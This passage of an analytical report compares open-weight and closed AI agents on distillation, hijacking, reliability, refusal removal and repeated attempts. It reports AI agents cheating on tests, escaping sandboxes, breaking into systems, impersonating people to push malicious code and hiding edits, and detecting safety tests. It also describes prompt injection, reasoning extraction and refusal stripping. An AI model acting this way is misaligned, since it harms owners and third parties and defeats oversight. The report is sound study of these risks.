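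If someone stole and published a leading model, the buffer would recover only in part. Closed developers would restore the gap in strength as they released better models, but the delay before uncontrolled users got the stolen model's abilities would be permanently lost. If the developer had not yet released the model, those users could even get it before paying customers did.

### How distillation works

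A company that wants to distil a closed model sends it a large number of prompts and saves the answers. The closed model is the teacher. After discarding poor answers, the company trains its own model, the student, to predict the rest one token at a time. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher actually wrote. The loss falls as the student finds the teacher's answers less surprising.

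In the original 2015 distillation technique, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token the teacher chose. Companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal all of these probabilities. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert at Interconnects, therefore describes today's distillation as a form of synthetic data, which is training material that a model writes. The teacher can also invent practice tasks or grade the student's attempts.

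Distillers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because it shows the student model how to reach the answer. Developers now hide or summarise this reasoning, and much of the contest between developers and distillers is over whether outsiders can trick a model into revealing it.

Distillation is also routine and often legitimate. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Elon Musk testified that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some degree and that AI companies generally distill one another's models (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). Sokhansanj objects to calling distillation theft, since a distiller never obtains the weights. The clearest legal problem is the use of false identities to get around access limits.

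### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies went through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, one of the three, MiniMax, redirected almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

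The numbers in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), from September, are much larger. It describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
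| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought saved conversations with Claude from data vendors.

Some of the alleged conduct bypassed the lag immediately because it required no training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as Kimi's. It also says DeepSeek did the same to selected customers using coding harnesses. An owner who had chosen a cheaper, weaker model was then unknowingly running an agent on Claude Opus. Anthropic's filters still applied, but Anthropic could not easily tell whose agent it was. These cases also cast some doubt on usage rankings, which record the model a customer requested rather than the one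 actually used.

Xiaomi allegedly saved its customers' sessions, many of them run through the personal agent OpenClaw, and replayed them to Claude to produce better training examples for its future models.

Anthropic reports that Z.ai, in its campaign, first tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of Fable's filters, and turned to another American company's best model, using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. The filters therefore protected Fable but did not keep those skills out of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Anthropic's own experiments also suggest that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from exchanges that contain little about either subject, because the teacher model's general reasoning carries over but its safeguards do not.

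OpenAI has made similar accusations. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models through ordinary conversations, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

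Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026), went further in a joint advisory that month. They called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Kimi K3 in July, so Moonshot would have had less than eight weeks to collect the data, train on it and release the model. Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for part of that time.

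The advisory gets at least one chronology wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but neither had been released by then, and R1 came out in January 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse and rely on account records that outsiders cannot inspect. Several companies describe the same pattern, so it seems well supported that large distillation campaigns exist, but there is less support for the claim that they are the core of Chinese development.

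### The defences of autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimated that new measures had cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes one of these measures. Claude's hidden reasoning travels back and forth in encrypted form during a long conversation, and distillers had learned to edit the earlier messages so that Claude would print it. Anthropic's system now checks whether the earlier messages, tools and instructions have changed. If they have, it returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, removes the reasoning.

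Anthropic introduced the check gradually. It covers only accounts created since 31 August on Claude Fable 5.1, so older accounts could be used to avoid it. It covers every account on Fable 5.2.

The journalist 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes two further defences against distillation. Classifiers block attempts to extract reasoning, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%, and accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and must pay for blocked requests. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. It says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of business from distillers.

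Anthropic also tested how much the hidden reasoning helps distillation. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective, but the summaries still produce a capable student.

A 90% cut may not reduce the benefit to distillers by 90% either. If it applied evenly to a campaign as large as Alibaba's, about 15 million exchanges would still get through, more than MiniMax collected in the campaign Anthropic reported in February. Anthropic found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

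OpenAI followed in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier messages succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers need this reasoning to supervise their agents, because it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A measure that keeps open-weight models further behind may therefore also make it harder for owners of closed-model agents to notice a mistake in time, although it would make no difference to owners who never check the reasoning.

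### How much of the lag does distillation explain?

Lambert doubted in February that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' progress, or that anyone could easily express its effect in months. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected perhaps 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model, but using such data well is a research problem, and adding a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse.

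Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving grades, also limits what a company can copy. The student model has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power. A company that relied on copying alone would miss much of what makes current models good.

Sokhansanj made the related point in July that DeepSeek was among China's strongest developers even though it had used Claude far less than Moonshot or MiniMax had. The September figures weaken this argument, since Anthropic counted about 80 times as many DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks of July as it had reported in February. Some of those were customers' requests that DeepSeek passed on, so they did not all become training data. Sokhansanj's broader complaint that nobody has measured how much distillation adds to the abilities of leading models is still valid.

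Comparing Amazon Ergo with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro might give a rough idea of how much illicit copying helps, since none of the distillation allegations described here concern Amazon. On Raschka's measure, Ergo trailed the frontier on 1 December by almost three months more than Kimi did. But the companies differ in many other ways, including their experience with large models. Moonshot also has worse access to advanced chips, so without distillation it might be further behind than Amazon.

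The new defences should provide better evidence of how much of the small lag comes from distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro still had a short lag when it came out in November, but Moonshot could have gathered much of its data before the strictest measures took effect. If a large part does come from distillation, open-weight models trained mostly on data from 2027 should fall further behind, unless distillers find new methods or turn to less protected teacher models. If the lag stays near three months, Lambert's doubts will look better founded.

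### Comparing the three routes

| Route | Likelihood | Speed | Who gains first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak by someone with authorised access | Low for leading closed models | Immediate | Anyone with the hardware |
| Theft by a state | Plausible, and possibly unnoticed | Immediate for the thief | The state |
| Theft by criminals or activists | Lower, if defences hold | Immediate if they publish | Buyers, or anyone with the hardware |
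| Distillation | Already common | Weeks to months | The developer, then everyone if it publishes |

Distillation cannot easily bring the lag to zero, because a distiller has to wait for access to the teacher model and then needs time to train. Withholding a model from the public protects it well from distillation. By September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. But withholding a model does not protect it from someone who breaks into the servers.

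Distillation matters most for everyday accidents caused by careless agents, because it steadily improves the cheap models that many of these agents use. A single theft matters more if the main danger is an agent that nobody can stop. Theft is much less likely than distillation, but one published copy of a sufficiently capable model would be enough to create that danger.

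## Are weaker open-weight agents safer, or only less well trained?

Low capability limits the worst that an agent can do, but it also makes ordinary mistakes more common and offers little protection against hijacking. Resistance to hijacking depends more on how a developer trains a model than on the model's capability, and so far Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have resisted it better than open-weight ones. The premise that a weaker agent does less harm is therefore fairly sound for rare, severe failures but doubtful for everyday ones.

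### Three sources of harm

An incompetent agent misreads its task or carries it out badly, for example by paying the wrong supplier or deleting the only copy of a folder. A more capable agent is more likely to get each task right. But owners tend to give larger jobs to agents that did well on smaller ones, so the remaining mistakes can do more damage.

An outsider can hijack an agent by planting instructions in an email, document or web page that the agent reads. The agent may obey them as though its owner had written them. A more capable model may be better at telling its owner's wishes from an outsider's, but once hijacked, it is also better at doing what the outsider wants.

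An agent can also pursue a goal competently by means its owner would never have approved, as OpenAI's agent did when it broke into the Medicare portal to finish some research. Higher capability directly worsens this kind of harm. A weak agent that tries to break into a server usually fails, so the buffer argument is most convincing here.

### Reliability at practical work

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the abilities and safeguards of what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so its results describe the model without any host's filters.

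CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI's method resembles Epoch's index and used 15 benchmarks and 35 models. The individual benchmark scores, in percent, are more informative than the overall estimate.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
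| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (turning a known flaw into an attack) | 21.4 | No result | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

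GLM-5.2 answered science questions about as well as the closed models, but did much worse on PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored significantly below Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

This combination could mislead a careless owner, who may judge a model by its answers to questions, conclude that it is as good as the best closed ones, and trust it with long practical jobs that it does far less reliably.

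Small differences in reliability also grow over a long run. If an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability e, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. An agent with a 1% chance of error per step completes 50 steps cleanly about 61% of the time, compared with 36% for an agent with a 2% chance. Checking the work every few steps can catch most of these mistakes early, but a reckless owner doesn't do this.

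A weak agent often fails by getting stuck, as GLM-5.2 did partway through AISI's simulated company network, and its owner then loses little more than the cost of the tokens. The harmful failures are those where the agent does the wrong thing and reports success. Benchmarks seldom separate these two kinds of failure, so scores of 42% and 78% show that the weaker model fails more often, but not how much more damage it does.

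### Hijacking

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. It is the largest public comparison of hijacking across closed and open-weight models described here. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to look for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and uses it to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer.

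Every model failed against some attacks. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8% against Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it was tested in, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37.

Dziemian and colleagues then tried a selection of successful attacks on all the models. Of these attacks, 53% worked on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 VL, 30% on Kimi K2 and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. None of the attacks that participants had developed against Qwen worked on Opus, but those that had worked on Opus succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attackers who learn to hijack the most resistant model can therefore reuse much of their work on the others.

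Capability explained little of the difference. Models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond were slightly harder to hijack, but with so few models the correlation (−0.31) could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, yet attackers succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model family and its training matter more than ability. Gemini's result also shows that keeping the weights closed doesn't guarantee resistance.

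The smaller Claude models were easier to hijack. The hijacking rate was 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. If the same holds for Chinese developers' models, the cheap Flash versions that many OpenClaw owners use will be more vulnerable than the larger ones.

Attackers in the contest could see the conversation, knew which action to aim for, and could keep trying different wordings. A stranger who emails thousands of unknown agents has none of these advantages, so real-world attack success rates per message should be lower. The differences between models are more informative than the rates.

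CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better. It built a simulated office with synthetic emails, calendar entries and documents, and planted attacks in all of them. It tried 31 published attacks on a separate set of scenarios and picked the most effective one for each model. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI also used an automated system that invents attacks against a particular model and keeps refining them. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed ones. This test involved only one malicious task and one place to plant the attack, so it is weaker evidence for a ranking than the contest.

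GLM-5.2's results suggest that a developer can make an open-weight model much harder to hijack without first matching the capabilities of frontier models. Careless owners would benefit too, because they don't want strangers to control their agents and so have no reason to remove the protection. OpenClaw's advice to use the strongest model for untrusted text is a reasonable rule of thumb, but an owner choosing between two models would learn more from a hijacking test than from a capability score.

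### Kimi K3 and the open connection

In August 2026 several outlets reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government test environment. An early version of the story, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), appeared before AISI had replied. A later version in Insurance Journal (2026) included AISI's reply. Frontier Security, an American company, had run the test with sandbox software that AISI gives away, and AISI was not involved. AISI attributed the problem to how Frontier had configured the software.

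The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that Frontier was testing Kimi K3's skill at defending computer systems, and a configuration mistake had left outgoing internet access open. The model found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's answers and read the solution from the disk, without attacking anyone.

Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that the lack of safeguards makes Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". The incident is weak evidence for this, because downloading a file over an open connection takes little skill. It does show that the model would take a shortcut its testers had not intended, and an agent that does this could cause trouble for an owner who describes a goal without saying which methods are not allowed.

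Closed models do this too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an automated monitor that searched records of cyber tests for out-of-bounds actions. Every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system that was not the target. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) reports rates including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. All five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* notes, so AISI's analysis doesn't show whether open-weight models cheat more.

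AISI found no clear tendency for cheating to rise or fall with capability, and thinks training shapes it a good deal. Even so, it warns that a more capable model may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to notice.

Like Kimi K3, OpenAI's models went looking for the answers to a test, but they used stolen credentials and further security flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports.

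AISI had a more serious incident of its own in July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

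The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. That fits the idea that a long deception requires a very capable model. But most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the pattern could be partly luck. Some of the instructions also misled the agent into believing it could not solve the exercise by permitted means.

These cases partly support the buffer argument. Kimi K3 copied an answer key, while stronger closed models broke into a company and impersonated people. However, Kimi K3 did not have to break in because the connection was open, and nobody knows what it would have done if the connection had been closed. The closed models also ran under test conditions unavailable to ordinary customers, whereas anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it as Frontier did.

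Weaker models may be easier to test reliably because they are less likely to recognise a test. Neo Research placed several Chinese models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation, and measured how often they recognised the test and adjusted their responses. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives scores of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM-5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning. If they are right, open-weight models will become harder to assess as they improve, and some of the safety found in current tests will become less certain.

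### What open-weight models refuse

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but the risk from careless delegation depends on whether a model also stops when an innocent task leads it towards a harmful action. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on both openly malicious questions and practical work, and got very different results.

CAISI first sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks, which tended to make the model's answers less detailed.

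CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which an agent has up to 300 turns to develop a working attack from a known browser flaw. The model never refused. The instructions did not mention any malicious purpose, and CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when no such purpose is stated. This result is more relevant to reckless deployment than the 30 questions are, because an agent that starts an attack while pursuing its owner's harmless goal has no malicious request to refuse either.

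GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, although less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate. These results matter mainly for malicious misuse, since few people who give an agent an ordinary task, such as managing their mailbox, would receive advice on dangerous pathogens.

Kimi K3 resembled GLM-5.2 in this respect. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations, though its cyber skills were well below those of the strongest American models.

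According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. This is consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions, because the wording and purpose of a request strongly affect whether a model refuses.

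SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concludes that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A model slightly behind the best can be more dangerous if it does whatever anyone asks. Closed models have weaknesses too. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks across Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, but Google and xAI can fix their models for everyone at once.

Refusals also hinder legitimate security work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the intrusion by OpenAI's models. An agent that will build an exploit is useful to a company testing its own systems for vulnerabilities, and the model often cannot identify the user.

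Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, but it has since helped write one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint proposal by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI. It describes how Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave Z.ai a chance to find problems while it could still hold the model back.

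The framework deliberately leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release making it worse. Open release may not make such an event more likely, but it does limit the possible responses, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

### Why trained-in refusals do not bind whoever holds the weights

During safety training, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that a refusal becomes the most probable response to certain requests. The knowledge needed for a harmful answer usually stays in those same weights, and no separate component blocks access to it.

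Someone who has the weights can therefore continue training the model on examples in which it complies, which makes refusals less likely again. The model has little to relearn because it already has the underlying skills. Another approach, called abliteration, suppresses the internal activity that accompanies refusals. A closed provider's customers cannot edit the weights this way or remove the filters that run on the provider's servers.

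*Kimi K2.5*, LLL's machine-written digest of an evaluation by researchers from several universities and institutes, reports that a tester cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% with under $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, and that the model kept its core abilities. Only one person has to do this, because they can publish the altered copy for people who couldn't make it themselves.

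Most careless owners do not want to remove safeguards, but some will damage them by accident when they adapt a model, as Özcan and colleagues warned. Tse and colleagues cite research in which even ordinary, harmless training data had this effect. An owner who leaves an agent unattended for weeks may also be slow to install a safer version if the developer publishes one.

Add-on filters are equally easy to disable, but Tse and colleagues think they are worth including with a release because they help prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users. A harness could ship with a filter turned on and a confirmation step before payments. Most owners who are too careless to check their agents would probably not bother to remove either one.

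### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers want safeguards that survive retraining. One approach is to make safety training so hard to undo that removing it takes almost as much work as training a new model. Progress has been limited. Researchers have broken leading "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to erase dangerous knowledge, by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples. The methods had only hidden the knowledge, and retraining made it accessible again.

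Filtering the training data looks more promising. If a model never sees certain material, removing its refusals doesn't expose a hidden skill. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist attempts to restore the missing abilities far better than models patched after training, and that filtering doesn't reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

Filtering has two weaknesses. Researchers do not know exactly which material gives rise to which ability, so developers cannot be sure what to remove. A model can also use the knowledge that was filtered out if somebody supplies it, and an agent with a web browser may look it up itself.

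Moonshot tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model at the end of 2026. The company removed cyber-related material from the training text and practice environments but kept general coding. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar unfiltered version, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

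Filtering reduced the increase in hacking ability from one release to the next, but the filtered model was still better at hacking than its predecessor. One likely reason is that attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, which limits how much a developer can remove without making the model worse at coding. Knowledge about particular pathogens may be easier to separate from the rest of what a model knows.

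Moonshot says it aims not to advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability with open weights. This is a modest commitment, because its models trail the frontier and could become much more dangerous without ever leading it. But if several developers filtered their training data seriously, they could widen the lag in one dangerous skill while keeping it short in everything else, and a careless owner who wants help with email would hardly notice.

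### Adding up the harm

The expected harm from a group of agents in a year is

H = N × f × D

where N is the number of agents, f is the average number of harmful failures per agent and D is the average damage per failure. A weaker model may reduce D but increase f. It may also increase N, because cheaper models let people run more agents.

Suppose that 10,000 careless owners run agents on Kimi K2 and another 10,000 on Claude Opus 4.5, and that each agent reads ten hostile messages a year. At the hijacking contest's rates of 4.8% for Kimi and 0.5% for Opus, f is 0.48 for Kimi and 0.05 for Opus. Suppose also that a hijacked Kimi agent does $500 of damage and a hijacked Opus agent does $1,500, because Opus carries out the attacker's instructions more skilfully.

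| | Agents (N) | Hijackings per agent (f) | Damage per hijacking (D) | Total harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 10,000 | 0.48 | $500 | $2.4 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10,000 | 0.05 | $1,500 | $0.75 million |

The Kimi agents do about three times as much harm in total. A hijacked Opus agent would have to do 9.6 times as much damage as a hijacked Kimi agent for the totals to match. If Kimi's lower price led people to run twice as many Kimi agents, their total harm would rise to $4.8 million.

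A rare disaster can reverse the result. Suppose that one Opus agent in 10,000 also breaks into a company's network on its own initiative and does $5 million of damage, while a Kimi agent that tries the same thing gets stuck. The total for Opus rises to $5.75 million, more than twice Kimi's original $2.4 million, even though almost every Opus owner is still better off. Such disasters could decide the comparison, and nobody has good estimates of how often they happen.

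The example also separates two effects that the buffer argument conflates. Moving careless owners from Opus to Kimi raises the harm from hijacking, because Kimi is easier to hijack. But if Kimi were as capable as Opus and still as easy to hijack as it is now, each hijacking would cost $1,500 and the total would be $7.2 million, three times as much as with the lag. Careless owners may therefore be safer on a well-trained closed model, while those who use a poorly trained open-weight model do less damage because it is less capable.

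## Can many cheap agents do the work of one frontier agent?

Many cheap agents can match one frontier agent when failed attempts have minor consequences and somebody can reliably tell a success from a failure. They cannot supply a skill that none of them has, and they do badly on long jobs unless someone checks the work along the way. Reckless owners rarely check, so extra agents help them less than one would expect from their number. The main exceptions are harms such as spam and fraud, which need only volume.

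### What repeated attempts can buy

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At AISI's prices of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, one attempt with Opus costs as much as about 44 with DeepSeek. If DeepSeek solves a difficult task one time in 20, its chance of solving it at least once in 44 independent attempts is about 90%. If it succeeds one time in 100, the chance is 36%.

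Not every open-weight model is this cheap. GLM-5.2 cost about 40% as much as Claude Opus 4.6, so the same budget buys only two attempts, which raises a 5% chance of success per attempt to just under 10%. Even for DeepSeek, 44 attempts may be too high an estimate, because the prices come from tasks that both models solved every time, and an agent that is struggling usually uses more tokens.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave the open-weight DeepSeek-Coder-V2 up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software faults. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one. Five DeepSeek attempts fixed 29.6% and cost about a fifth as much as one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fixed 26.7%.

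If each DeepSeek attempt had had an independent 15.9% chance of fixing a given fault, five attempts would have fixed 58% of the faults, about twice the share they actually fixed.

### Attempts that fail together

An agent that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again. In the extreme case, a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has an average success rate of 50%, whether it gets one attempt at each task or a thousand. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share conditions, such as the difficulty of the task or the wording of the prompt, the true chance of success never exceeds the formula's answer and is usually lower.

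*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough correction, in which k attempts whose results have a correlation of ρ are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, DeepSeek's 44 attempts are worth about eight, and its 90% chance falls to about 35%.

Current agents show the same pattern. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 programming requests each, taken from the histories of real projects. Each request builds on the code the agent left after the previous one. The agent starts every request in a new conversation and never learns whether its earlier work was right. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test. The table shows the share of chains that each of four models completed. The last column is calculated from the formula.

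| Model | One attempt | At least one success in eight | Eight independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 83.9% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 63.9% | 99.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 77.5% | 99.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 68.2% | 99.1% |

Eight attempts by GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model popular with OpenClaw owners, beat one attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten models. Eight attempts by Kimi K3 also beat it, but narrowly. So repetition can make up for a real difference in ability, although it helps far less than the formula predicts. Some chains were too hard for every model, and on 16% of chains all ten failed on the first attempt.

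Mixing different models makes the attempts less alike, but only somewhat. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested two agents running on the same model, which failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If their failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of the missions. Both failed on 36.3%, so the second agent rarely succeeded where the first had not. When the two agents used models from different companies, their failures were less correlated but still not independent.

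### Knowing which attempt worked

Someone also has to identify the successful attempt. An owner who runs GLM-5.3-Flash eight times on a chain and picks one result at random has a 51% chance of success, the same as with a single run.

Some tasks show whether an attempt succeeded, as when a password opens an account or a proof checker accepts a proof. Without such a check, extra attempts soon stop helping. When Brown and colleagues gave a small Llama model mathematics problems, the share with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% after 100 attempts to 98.4% after 10,000. But choosing the most common answer, or using another model's scores to choose, raised the share answered correctly only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

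Models are also poor judges of finished code. Cuadron and Gupta asked each of their ten models whether pieces of code were correct, and the models were right 53% of the time on average. The lenient ones, which included Claude, GLM and Kimi models, accepted 77 to 95% of the faulty code. The strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41 to 58% of the correct code.

If the check on results is faulty, extra attempts can raise the success rate only up to a limit. Suppose an attempt has a 5% chance of being right and a 5% chance of being wrong in a way the check misses. Half of the accepted results will then be wrong, however many attempts the owner pays for. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that weaker models produced more of these undetected errors on two programming benchmarks. Some models could therefore never match a single attempt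 by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. If a wrong result does more harm than a right one does good, the best number of attempts is often below five and sometimes zero.

A stronger checker helps, but then the system again depends on a capable model. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) used agents to look for faults in code that other agents had moved to new software. How often the checking agent found a fault changed by about two percentage points when its prompt and effort were changed, and by 30 points when its model was changed.

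Owners can also train a small model to choose between an agent's possible next actions. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes one that intervenes at only 3.4% of steps. It raised the success rate of the open-weight MiniMax-M2.7 from 75.5% to 77.2% and added 9% to the cost. The gain is good value, but it closes little of the gap with frontier agents.

### Long chains

Suppose a job has ten steps and a cheap agent gets each one right with probability 0.7. It completes the whole job with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%.

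Now suppose that a reliable check follows every step and the agent may try each step up to three times. The chance of completing a step is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and the chance of completing all ten is about 76%. The agent averages fewer than 1.4 attempts per step, because most steps succeed the first time.

| Arrangement | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| Cheap agent, one attempt per step | 3% |
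| Cheap agent, whole job attempted three times, checked only at the end | 8% |
| Cheap agent, up to three attempts per step, reliable check after each | 76% |
| The same, but the check accepts 80% of wrong steps | 5% |
| Stronger agent, 0.95 per step, one attempt and no checks | 60% |

The cheap agent with reliable checks does better than a much more capable agent without checks, but it loses almost all of the benefit if the check is as lenient as the model reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study.

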